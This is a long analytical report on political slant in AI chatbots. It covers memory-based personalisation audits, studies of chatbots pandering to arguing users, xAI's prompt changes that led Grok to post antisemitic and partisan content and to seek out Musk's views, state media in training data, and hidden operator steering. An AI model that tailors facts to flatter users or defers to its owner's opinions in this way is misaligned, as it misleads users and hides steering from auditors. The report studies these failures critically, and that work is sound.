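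The first two rows of the table measure different things. The first counts changes in any direction, and a small, uniform shift towards each user's party would hardly affect it. Suppose two answers usually differ by 0.5 points, equally often in each direction. Moving one by 0.1 widens the gap to 0.6 half the time and narrows it to 0.4 the other half, so the average stays at 0.5. Memory therefore probably changed some answers by much more than 0.1, and often in ways that did not favour the user's party.

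The evidence for the partisan shift is weaker than the evidence that memory changed the answers at all. After the election, the estimated shift was close to the earlier one but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright before the election, so any slant had to be subtler. CITP found no substantial difference in the sources or tone of personalised answers, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. For example, if someone had discussed a union contract with ChatGPT, its answer might begin with the candidates' records on labour. CITP inferred the role of emphasis largely by ruling out other explanations, and measuring emphasis directly would be more convincing.

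CITP calls both analyses preliminary and says the numbers may change. Using LLM judges is less of a problem here than in most audits, because a judge that rates every answer too far to the left does so with memory on and off, and the error cancels out. But a personal detail, such as a mention of the user's church or trade union, might affect a rating if the judges treated it as a sign of slant, and that error would not cancel out.

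The audit may also understate personalisation. ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison answers were not completely impersonal. Many participants had also given it little political information to use. When participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them, it reported earlier conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of them (50% in the second audit). If the entire shift came from that 41%, their answers moved by about 0.24 standard deviations (0.10 ÷ 0.41).

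MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes experiments that help explain why political history would matter. Models reflected a user's political views more closely only when the earlier conversation had revealed something about those views. When asked, users said the models had worked out their views correctly about half of the time, according to MIT News. Wrong guesses may be one reason the average shift towards users' own parties was so small.

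### Simulated users who argued their case

The effects are much larger when a user argues with the assistant. In *AI Pandering*, a March 2026 preprint, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American voter, from a populist right-wing activist to a progressive left-wing one. Each simulated voter discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o or Grok in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. They never stated their ideology, but they argued for their positions over several turns. The researchers ran each combination of voter and tone 100 times.

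The abstract of *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. This is less alarming than it sounds, partly because DeepSeek was told to persuade the chatbot and to end the conversation once it believed it had succeeded, so it judged what counted as agreement. Many of the positions were also easy to accept. A balanced assistant could agree both with the right-wing activist that people have a right to question official medical claims and with the mainstream liberal that doctors and regulators should determine whether vaccines are safe.

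The factual questions at the end of the session are better evidence. The researchers asked every chatbot the same ones, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave the right-wing activist a clear "no" in about 60–70% of its answers, depending on the tone of the conversation, compared with over 85% for the centrist and the two left-wing voters. Grok gave a clear "no" about 75% of the time to liberal voters and 65% to the activist. The other answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. The conclusion was usually the same, but the activist could come away thinking the question is more open than it is.

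The chatbots did not adapt all their factual answers in this way. In practically all conversations, ChatGPT rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking. Its explanation of global warming did not vary with the user's politics either. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the election question left more room for hedging.

Bisbee and colleagues also found that the chatbots recommended different news outlets to liberal and conservative voters, whereas CITP found no substantial difference in sources. Both findings can be true, because Bisbee and colleagues tested chatbots after a long political argument in the same session, while CITP tested ChatGPT's memory of ordinary use. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit because people tend to argue less coherently than DeepSeek does. The version of ChatGPT they tested is also now out of date.

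To see whether real users get similar treatment, the researchers examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They excluded conversations where the user asked for a particular political perspective. Using 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", they scored the user's and the chatbot's sides of each conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). For each extra point in the user's score, the chatbot's score was 0.32 higher on average. Answers to a user who used only conservative terms would therefore score 0.64 higher, on average, than answers to a user who used only liberal terms.

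Some of this is normal in conversation. People are easier to follow when they repeat each other's words, and replacing "death tax" with "estate tax" can sound like a rebuke. But a partisan term often contains a claim, and an assistant that repeats the term can seem to endorse the claim.

### The same question in each side's words

A user can reveal their politics in a single sentence. *Framing the Narrative*, a preregistered study from 2026, tested this on ten models and ten disputed subjects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one matched pair, the researchers asked whether the UK should provide military assistance, and changed only the terms for who would receive it and why:

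| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who would receive the assistance | "the Ukrainian government" | "the Kiev regime" |
| What it would respond to | "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | "Russia's special military operation" |

The models answered some questions by choosing from five options and others in up to 50 words. Three LLM judges placed the written answers on the same five-point scale. Averaged over all models and both formats, the two sides' terms produced answers 0.74 points apart. Changing the terms moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three commercial models.

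The commercial models' written answers are the closest to ordinary use, and they varied less than the overall average suggests. Different terms moved them by only 0.25 to 0.36 points and reversed the side they took in 1.2% of pairs. These commercial models were small and cheap (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), so the larger models behind the main assistants may respond differently.

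The researchers also built an assumption into some questions. They asked, for example, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" and, as its counterpart, how immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits. Answers to such questions differed by 1.14 points on average. Part of that gap comes from the model doing as asked, since a "how" question calls for an explanation and 50 words leave little room to dispute the premise. Still, a user who doesn't know that the premise is disputed needs to be told.

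In a third test, the researchers placed a short description of the user before an unchanged survey question. Calling the user liberal instead of conservative moved the answers by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the open models. The user's race, sex, age and education had little effect, at least when the description also stated the user's politics.

Earlier studies found the same tendency in older systems. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed.

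### How personalised slant differs from fixed slant

An assistant with a fixed slant leans the same way for everybody, while one with a personalised slant leans towards whoever is asking. The two can also occur together, as in this invented example, which uses the Princeton judges' scale:

| | Democrat's answer | Republican's answer | Average | Blank account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed slant | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
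| Personalised slant | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, every user would get an answer that favoured their own side, but an auditor who used a blank account or averaged the answers of all users would find the assistant neutral. In the third row, an auditor would find the fixed slant but miss that Democrats get twice that slant and Republicans get none.

A blank account may not be a neutral test. *Framing the Narrative* cites a 2026 study by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, who found that models' scores on political questionnaires changed with the stated identity of the person asking.

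A fixed slant pushes everyone in the same direction and, if strong enough, could change who wins an election. A personalised slant pushes the two sides in opposite directions, so its effects on the overall vote may cancel out while people become surer of what they already thought. The researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that the risk is leaving a conversation "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

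In the Princeton audits, the fixed part looks much larger than the personalised part. The team asked one set of news questions both before and after the election, and the answers averaged −0.93 and −0.92, according to CITP Blog. Both averages are more than ten times the size of the shift towards the user's own party. Some of this may reflect the news itself, because an accurate report of a bad week for a Republican administration will tend to help Democrats. But the averages suggest that the bottom row of the table describes ChatGPT better than the middle one, with a personalised part far smaller than in the example.

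A Financial Times analysis compared chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses and found that all the major ones nudge users towards more moderate positions, Hvylya reports. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This seems to contradict the idea that assistants confirm people's views, but both can be true. If a committed Republican at +2 gets an answer at −0.4 instead of −0.5, personalisation has moved the answer towards them, but the answer is still far to the left of their own view. With shifts as small as those in the Princeton audit, an assistant could personalise its answers and still challenge most strong partisans. It would probably challenge them less in a long argument like those in *AI Pandering*.

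None of these audits measured what the personalised answers did to readers, so the claim that they entrench people's views is plausible but untested.

### When fitting an answer to the user is useful

The best argument for personalisation is that people have different reasons for asking. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter whom NPR followed, told ChatGPT that he usually votes for Republicans unless they belong to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is left-wing on immigration. ChatGPT offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Ignoring those criteria would have made the answer less useful to him and no fairer to the candidates.

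A user's concerns can reasonably decide which subjects an answer covers and in what order, but they should not change the facts or how certain those facts are. If a ballot measure would cut property tax by $300 a year and close two libraries, an assistant can begin with the saving for a homeowner worried about bills, and with the closures for a parent who takes a child to the library every week. Its account is slanted if it never tells the homeowner about the closures, or if it tells the parent that the libraries will close but tells the homeowner that "critics claim" they will.

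By this standard, ChatGPT went wrong on illegal voting. The number of illegal immigrants who voted in 2020 doesn't depend on who asks, so the right-wing activist should have got a clear "no" as often as the centrist did.

For a study of the 2024 election, researchers at MIT and elsewhere collected more than 16 million answers from 12 models. When asked about US health care, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stressed wider access and affordability to a self-described Democrat, and market solutions and lower costs to a Republican, according to Polityka's *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*. The models kept to the facts in both versions, but these users had only named their party and hadn't said what concerned them. A Republican with a chronic illness may care more about access than about markets. When a model guesses people's priorities from their party, it gives them their party's view of the subject,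 and they may not realise that other people get a different answer.

Memory raises the same problem less visibly. In the Princeton audit, each question had the same wording with memory on and off, so both versions included any concern the user stated in it. Memory could have added something relevant, such as a recent complaint about childcare bills. It could also have added a guess about the user's politics. The audit can't show which it added, and a user would find it just as hard to tell.

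Developers' promises of neutrality can still allow answers to vary with the user. Google says its tools should "offer a range of perspectives" on political questions, according to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026). An assistant could do this in every answer and still put each user's preferred perspective first.

Sarah Cen, one of the researchers on the 2024 election study, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. This would help because people can't list concerns about things they haven't heard of, so even an accurate tailored answer can leave those things out. The homeowner would learn about the libraries before deciding that only the tax bill mattered. But the conversation would be slower, and a generic answer would still carry whatever fixed slant the assistant has.

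## Slant set by owners and governments

The company that owns an assistant can change its answers for every user at once, while personalisation changes them for one user at a time. Sometimes the company only has to edit a single line of the system prompt. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, repeatedly changed the instructions of its assistant Grok in 2025, and some of the results were so strange that outsiders could work out much of what had happened. Governments can also influence answers, by setting rules for AI companies or filling the web with text that models are later trained on.

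### Grok's changing instructions

Grok has its own app and replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, it stopped using results with claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change. Bigger changes followed in May and July.

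| Date (2025) | Change | What Grok then posted | What xAI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 May | Someone altered the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, in reply to a dog photo and a question about baseball | Restored the old prompt and called the change unauthorised |
| 6 July | A new line told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well | A warning that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" | Removed the line on 8 July |
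| 7–8 July | A software update brought back old instructions for 16 hours | Praise for Adolf Hitler, and the name "MechaHitler" for itself | Paused the bot's replies, apologised and removed the old code |
| 11 July | New instructions told Grok not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media | A claim that there are only two genders, three days after it had called the number "potentially infinite" | Allowed "politically incorrect" claims again on 15 July |

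In May, Grok kept bringing up South Africa even after users complained and it apologised, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A day later, it cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI said whoever changed the prompt had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

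The exact wording of the May instruction is still uncertain. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept "white genocide" as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* warns that models often invent such details.

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links Grok's antisemitic posts in July to the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI had added over the weekend. But xAI blamed the software update of 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its engineers ran the bot with and without particular instructions and found three that caused the trouble. In xAI's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, one of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically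 correct". The other two were to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, so Grok produced more hate speech in threads that were already full of it.

Both explanations may be partly right. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users had noticed a shift to the right, which an outside expert attributed to the new prompt. The line added over the weekend could explain that shift, while the older instructions could explain the extremist posts. If so, the prompt that xAI had been publishing since May may not have shown the most harmful instructions.

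The New York Times later tested successive versions of xAI's instructions by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports, for example, that under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk promised a fix after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. Under the July prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

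According to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The count alone is weak evidence of a general shift. If 21 answers moved right and 14 left, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. But the division by topic suggests that the changes weren't random, and a version of Grok for businesses, which had none of these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The prompts therefore clearly affected the answers, but xAI could not move them in the direction Musk seemed to want on every subject.

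### Why a milder change could go unnoticed

People noticed the May change because Grok's answers to unrelated questions discussed South Africa. They noticed the worst July posts because praise for Hitler is shocking in any context, and because anyone on X could see and share them. Google's Gemini had a similar failure in 2024, when it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and users could see the mistake in a single picture. Google said that the image generator sometimes "overcompensated" for diversity, and suspended the feature.

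A smaller change in July attracted much less attention at first. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WBUR (2025) reports that Musk objected and promised to fix it by morning, and that Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of his. Both answers are opinions, so a fact-checker could not call either false. Without Musk's public promise, someone who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect the owner had intervened.

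A change in how often an assistant uses a frame is even harder to spot. Suppose an assistant used to describe regulation as a burden in 50% of its answers and now does so in 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 93 answers from before the change and 93 from after. For a rise from 50% to 55%, the auditor would need nearly 1,600 from each period. If nobody had saved the earlier answers, the comparison might be impossible. The Times could make its comparison because xAI had published the old prompts.

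Publishing a prompt doesn't reveal everything an owner can change either. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its words. The tests also can't rule out that different search results contributed.

An assistant can even adopt its owner's views without being told to. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or Israel. Its prompt asked for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Willison reported xAI's explanation that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what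 xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. When users asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it compared arguments from several sources. xAI then told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

Grok 4 displayed its searches, so users could see Musk's name in them. If the model had learned his positions in training, users would have seen only the answer. Later evidence doesn't settle whether xAI still steers Grok, because Convovo's researchers couldn't read the hidden text that came with their requests.

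### Scripted Chinese news in training data

A government can affect an assistant without asking anything of the company that makes it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces how news written or selected by the Chinese state gets into models, including American ones.

The researchers began with two collections of state-coordinated news. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They compared these with about 189 million Chinese web pages in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and looked for shared runs of five words. If no run repeats within a document, their measure of similarity is:

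similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in the article × runs in the web page)

The researchers counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. For example, a web page with 400 runs would match an article with 100 runs if they shared 40 (40 ÷ √40,000 = 0.2). People who read the matched documents generally suspected copying. The researchers found more than 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the pages, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

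Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking official websites. State media are also easier to collect than many independent newspapers because they are often free to read.

The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the models' output for signs of state-coordinated news. They gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such news and checked whether the models produced the other ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the training data included such material, but not that it changed the models' answers.

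To test that, the team further trained three copies of Llama 2 13b, a small open model from Meta whose original training data included relatively little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same subjects, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

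The 80% is the share of comparisons in which the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the government, so 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't measure how many answers praised the government or how much more favourable they were, but some differences were large. After 64,000 documents of training, the researchers asked each copy whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is. The copy trained on unscripted state news called the system a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

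This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. It probably exaggerates the effect in a commercial model, which reads scripted news mixed with an enormous amount of other text. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers more favourable, though by less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general. (Writers in China work under censorship, so that part may not be free of state influence either.)

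The researchers looked for the same difference between languages in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers in a common language without knowing which was which. The research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language version about half the time.

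The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, the models' answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and unfree countries differ from free ones in other ways, but it is unlikely that those differences would always favour the people in power.

The *Nature* paper tested models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the main audits on current models, adding a country, and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. They completed more ordinary phrases too, so this doesn't by itself mean that state media now influence them more.

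This slant can arise without anyone planning it. Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* quotes Margaret Roberts, another of the researchers, as saying that the study is "not evidence that AI companies set out to curry favor with those governments". The study also doesn't show that the governments had chatbots in mind, though they have a reason to now that the effect is public. Other institutions can have a similar effect, and it need not be harmful. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues found signs that countries' public health messages influence models' answers about vaccination schedules.

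China also controls its own companies' models directly. Its rules require developers to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. The answers can't show whether this comes from the rules, the training data or both.

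### Why the answers don't reveal the cause

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof that this problem is general. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text and then choosing a fragment. The operator's software can change these probabilities before the model chooses, without retraining it or adding anything to the prompt. Camargo's example is regulation, which an answer can truthfully present as protection for consumers or as a burden on companies.

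Suppose model A uses the two frames equally often, but its operator wants protection 70% of the time. The operator multiplies the weight of each frame by:

multiplier = share the operator wants ÷ the model's own share

| | Protection | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A on its own | 50% | 50% |
| Operator's multiplier | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Model A as users see it | 70% | 30% |
| Model B, with no steering | 70% | 30% |

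Users of both systems get protection and burden in exactly the same proportions. Asking more questions would help an auditor estimate the 70% more accurately, but could never show whether an operator had steered the model. The same calculation works for any mixture of answers, as long as the original model has some chance of giving each one. A hidden prompt, a choice of search results or a change in training can also produce matching answers.

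The proof is simple, as Camargo acknowledges, and it applies only to someone who can see the answers and nothing else. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* is a preprint by a single author, who works at a consultancy, and it presents no evidence that any major company steers political answers in this way.

People with more access to a model can often better identify what causes its slant, as xAI's engineers and the Times did by varying Grok's instructions, and Waight and colleagues did by retraining an open model. Even switching off web search, as Convovo did, can rule out one possible cause. Without such access, outsiders struggle to separate the effects of training data, supported languages and moderation rules because, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes, a developer's home region affects all three at once.

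Camargo suggests that companies could provide signed records of the model, settings and software behind their assistants' answers, and log every change. An auditor could then check whether a company was running the system it had declared. The records would show who had changed the answers and when, but people would still have to judge whether the declared settings were fair.

### What the rules in force reach

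In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy should be truthful and should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. If the government cancels a contract because a company broke these terms, it can charge the company for removing the model.

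In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents about each model, such as its acceptable-use policy and a description of how it works. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as their system prompts, and generally does not require them to hand over the model itself.

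The European Union's AI Act covers private companies as well. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

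Suppose an assistant mildly favours presenting regulation as a burden. What each law would reach depends on how the slant got there:

| Source of the slant | US order | Article 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A secret instruction in a model sold to a US agency | Probably covered, if the agency can prove intent | Outside its scope unless the system or its output is used in the EU |
| The same instruction in a consumer app | Not covered | Covered only if it distorts decisions and significant harm is likely |
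| An instruction the company has published | Probably allowed if users can readily find it | Harder to call deceptive, with the same test of harm |
| Training data that nobody meant to be slanted | Not covered by the ban on intentional judgements | Unlikely to count as purposeful manipulation |

The US order depends on intent, which an auditor can't infer from the answers. An agency would need internal documents or a witness to prove it. The neutrality principle largely doesn't cover latent bias that nobody intended, though the truthfulness principle could still apply if the bias made an answer untrue.

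The main obstacle under Article 5 is proving harm. It would be hard to show that an effect as small as that of GPT-4o's default history summaries seriously harmed any one reader. A regulator could add up the effects on many people, as Camargo suggests, and argue that slanted answers harmed voters as a group by changing an election result. It would then have to show that the answers caused that result.

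The mildest framing is therefore mostly lawful in both the United States and Europe. This is partly deliberate, because a law that banned every one-sided summary would also ban newspapers' ordinary editorial choices if it applied to them.

### Whether neutrality rules impose a slant

Critics of neutrality rules argue that someone has to define neutrality, and governments will define it to suit themselves. The US order, for example, calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an ideological dogma and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas it objects to, but names no dogma from the right. A company that wants federal contracts has more reason to avoid offending the administration than to avoid offending its opponents. Since most companies sell much the same model to everybody, the public would get the cautious version too.

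Grok's case gives the critics some support. Its July instructions were to act independently and not to trust secondary sources blindly. Under these neutral-sounding instructions, many of its answers moved to the right. An instruction to distrust the established press isn't neutral if one side relies on that press more than the other.

Supporters of such rules reply that without them, slant would still be set by unelected owners such as Musk, who need not explain their choices. As a customer, the government can also reasonably refuse to buy a tool that misleads its staff. US courts generally give the government more freedom to decide what it buys than to regulate what companies publish, although the Supreme Court has ruled that the government can't use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

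The reply is convincing for only some rules. Requiring companies to disclose their instructions takes no definition of neutrality, and requiring them to treat matched pairs of requests alike takes one only for choosing the pairs. Companies can also adopt such standards voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it put instructions on even-handedness in Claude's system prompt. A list of forbidden ideas is much harder to defend. A future Democratic administration could keep nearly every word of the order, replace DEI with "climate denial", and put the same pressure on companies in the other direction.

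## How to recognise slant in an assistant's answers

The law doesn't restrict most mild slant and companies rarely explain how it arises, so readers and auditors have to look for it in the answers. One answer is seldom enough, because a slant shows only across many choices of order, hedge, verb or source, each of which is "individually defensible", as Phan and colleagues put it.

The reader also never sees the answer that someone asking about the other side would get. Chance can look like slant too. If an assistant chose at random whether to put a policy's costs or benefits first, three answers in a row would open the same way a quarter of the time.

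### A procedure for readers

1. Before asking, write down what you think and which considerations matter most to you. Afterwards you can see which ideas came from the assistant and which of yours it left out.
2. Ask your question, then swap the sides and ask again. For a ballot measure, ask for the best case for voting yes, then for the best case for voting no. For a politician, ask the same thing about an opponent with a similar record in office.
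3. Use a fresh chat for every question, with memory off, and ask each version several times. In a single chat, your earlier question can influence the later answer.
4. Compare the answers' length, order, hedges, labels and sources, and the verbs that introduce each side's statements.
5. Rewrite each answer as a list of bare facts, without adjectives or loaded verbs. If the lists are equally full, any slant was probably in the wording. If one list is much thinner, look for what the assistant left out.
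6. Ask what a well-informed supporter of the other side would call missing. That side's own website is often the quickest place to find out.
7. Check the most important claims in a primary source, such as the text of the measure, the official cost estimate or a voting record. Look for omissions as well as mistakes.

Repeating the questions helps a reader tell slant from chance. Suppose a reader asks about each of two parties' policies three times, and all three answers about one party end on a criticism while none about the other does. Chance alone would put all three critical endings with the same party one time in ten. With five answers per party and five critical endings in total, a complete split would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but a split of four against one would still happen about 20% of the time.

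It also helps to decide in advance which features to compare. Someone who checks ten unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one.

Collecting ten answers is too much work for most questions. Making one swap and checking the official text takes a few minutes and will catch the largest differences. Auditors are better placed to find smaller ones.

An assistant's description of its own politics may not match its answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models tended to place themselves in the political centre, while their responses to individual political statements put them on the libertarian left. Such questionnaires are crude, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on asking an assistant whether it is biased.

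General distrust is no substitute for recognising slant, because a reader who discounts everything an assistant writes also loses the accurate parts. The warnings in the autocomplete experiments failed, but *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people who believe a model is biased are harder to persuade. One version of its warning told Republicans that models like ChatGPT absorb a left-wing slant from their training data, and told Democrats that they absorb a right-wing one. A warning may work better when it names a direction, especially one the reader dislikes. But the two groups got opposite warnings about the same kind of system, so their resistance doesn't show that they had recognised any slant.

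Nobody appears to have tested whether the whole procedure protects a reader's opinions. Noticing bias did not clearly protect people in the budget experiment, but the procedure also supplies arguments and facts that the original answer lacked.

### Two invented mayors

Suppose a reader asks an assistant how two mayors' main policies turned out. Lind is on the left and Moss on the right.

| Mayor | The assistant's answer |
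| --- | --- |
| Lind | "Mayor Lind's popular free-bus scheme raised passenger numbers by 18% in its first year. The city auditor found that it eased congestion. Critics claim that it went over budget, but commuters have welcomed it." |
| Moss | "Mayor Moss's controversial business tax cut cost the city $12 million, $3 million more than planned. The mayor's office claims that it created 400 jobs, although some of these may have appeared anyway. Shop owners have welcomed it, but unions say it starved public services." |

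Both answers include a benefit, an overspend and a favourable reaction, and neither contains an obvious falsehood. A tally shows how differently the assistant treated the two mayors.

| Feature | Lind | Moss | Could the facts justify the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words about benefits | 27 of 34 | 14 of 45 | Only if Moss's policy did worse |
| Opening fact | More passengers | The cost | Hardly, since both policies had a benefit and a cost |
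| Overspend | "Critics claim", with no figure | Stated as fact, with a figure | Only if Lind's overspend is in dispute |
| Main benefit | Stated as fact | "The mayor's office claims" | Yes, if only Lind's figure has independent support |
| Doubt about the cause | None | Some jobs "may have appeared anyway" | Yes, if nobody has studied where the jobs came from |
| Label | "Popular" | "Controversial" | Only if opinion polls differ |
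| Last words | Commuters' approval | Unions' complaint | Only if Lind's scheme had no serious opponents |

The longer answer is less favourable, so the number of words about benefits is a better guide to slant here than total length.

The reader then looks up the city's accounts and finds that the bus scheme cost $14 million, $4 million more than planned. "Critics claim" is unfair because the overspend is in the accounts. A local poll found 56% support for the free buses and 54% for the tax cut, which doesn't justify calling one popular and the other controversial.

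The assistant's caution about the jobs was reasonable. The city counted the bus passengers and its auditor studied the traffic, but the figure of 400 jobs comes only from the mayor's office, and nobody has checked it.

In neutral words, Lind's scheme raised passenger numbers by 18%, eased congestion according to the auditor, and cost $14 million, which was $4 million over budget. Moss's tax cut created 400 jobs according to his own office, and cost $12 million, which was $3 million over budget. Lind's policy still has better evidence, so fair answers needn't make the two mayors look equally successful.

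This tally is good evidence that the two answers are slanted but weak evidence about the assistant. The same questions might produce different answers tomorrow. The assistant might also favour free buses over tax cuts, whichever party introduces them. An auditor could check this by swapping only the party labels.

The tally also can't show how much an answer would change a reader's opinion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind researchers with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of decisions about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. An answer with seven slanted features may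 therefore influence readers no more than an answer with two.

### Why small effects need large studies

To find out whether slanted answers change minds, researchers have to compare groups of people, and the groups need to be large. Statisticians usually plan an experiment to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the requirement is:

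participants per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Effect size (d) | Participants per group | An effect of about this size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 63 | Slanted autocomplete on the text people wrote |
| 0.28 | 200 | Liberal history summaries on opinions |
| 0.14 | 800 | Default GPT-4o history summaries on opinions |
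| 0.05 | 6,280 | An effect about a third as large as the default summaries' |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. This helps to explain why GPT-4o's default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. About 478 people read each version. If the true effect was 0.14, an experiment of that size had roughly a 58% chance of detecting it. If each political group had a third of those readers, the chance of detecting the effect within a group would fall to about 24%, and the experiment would miss it in all three groups about 44% of the time.

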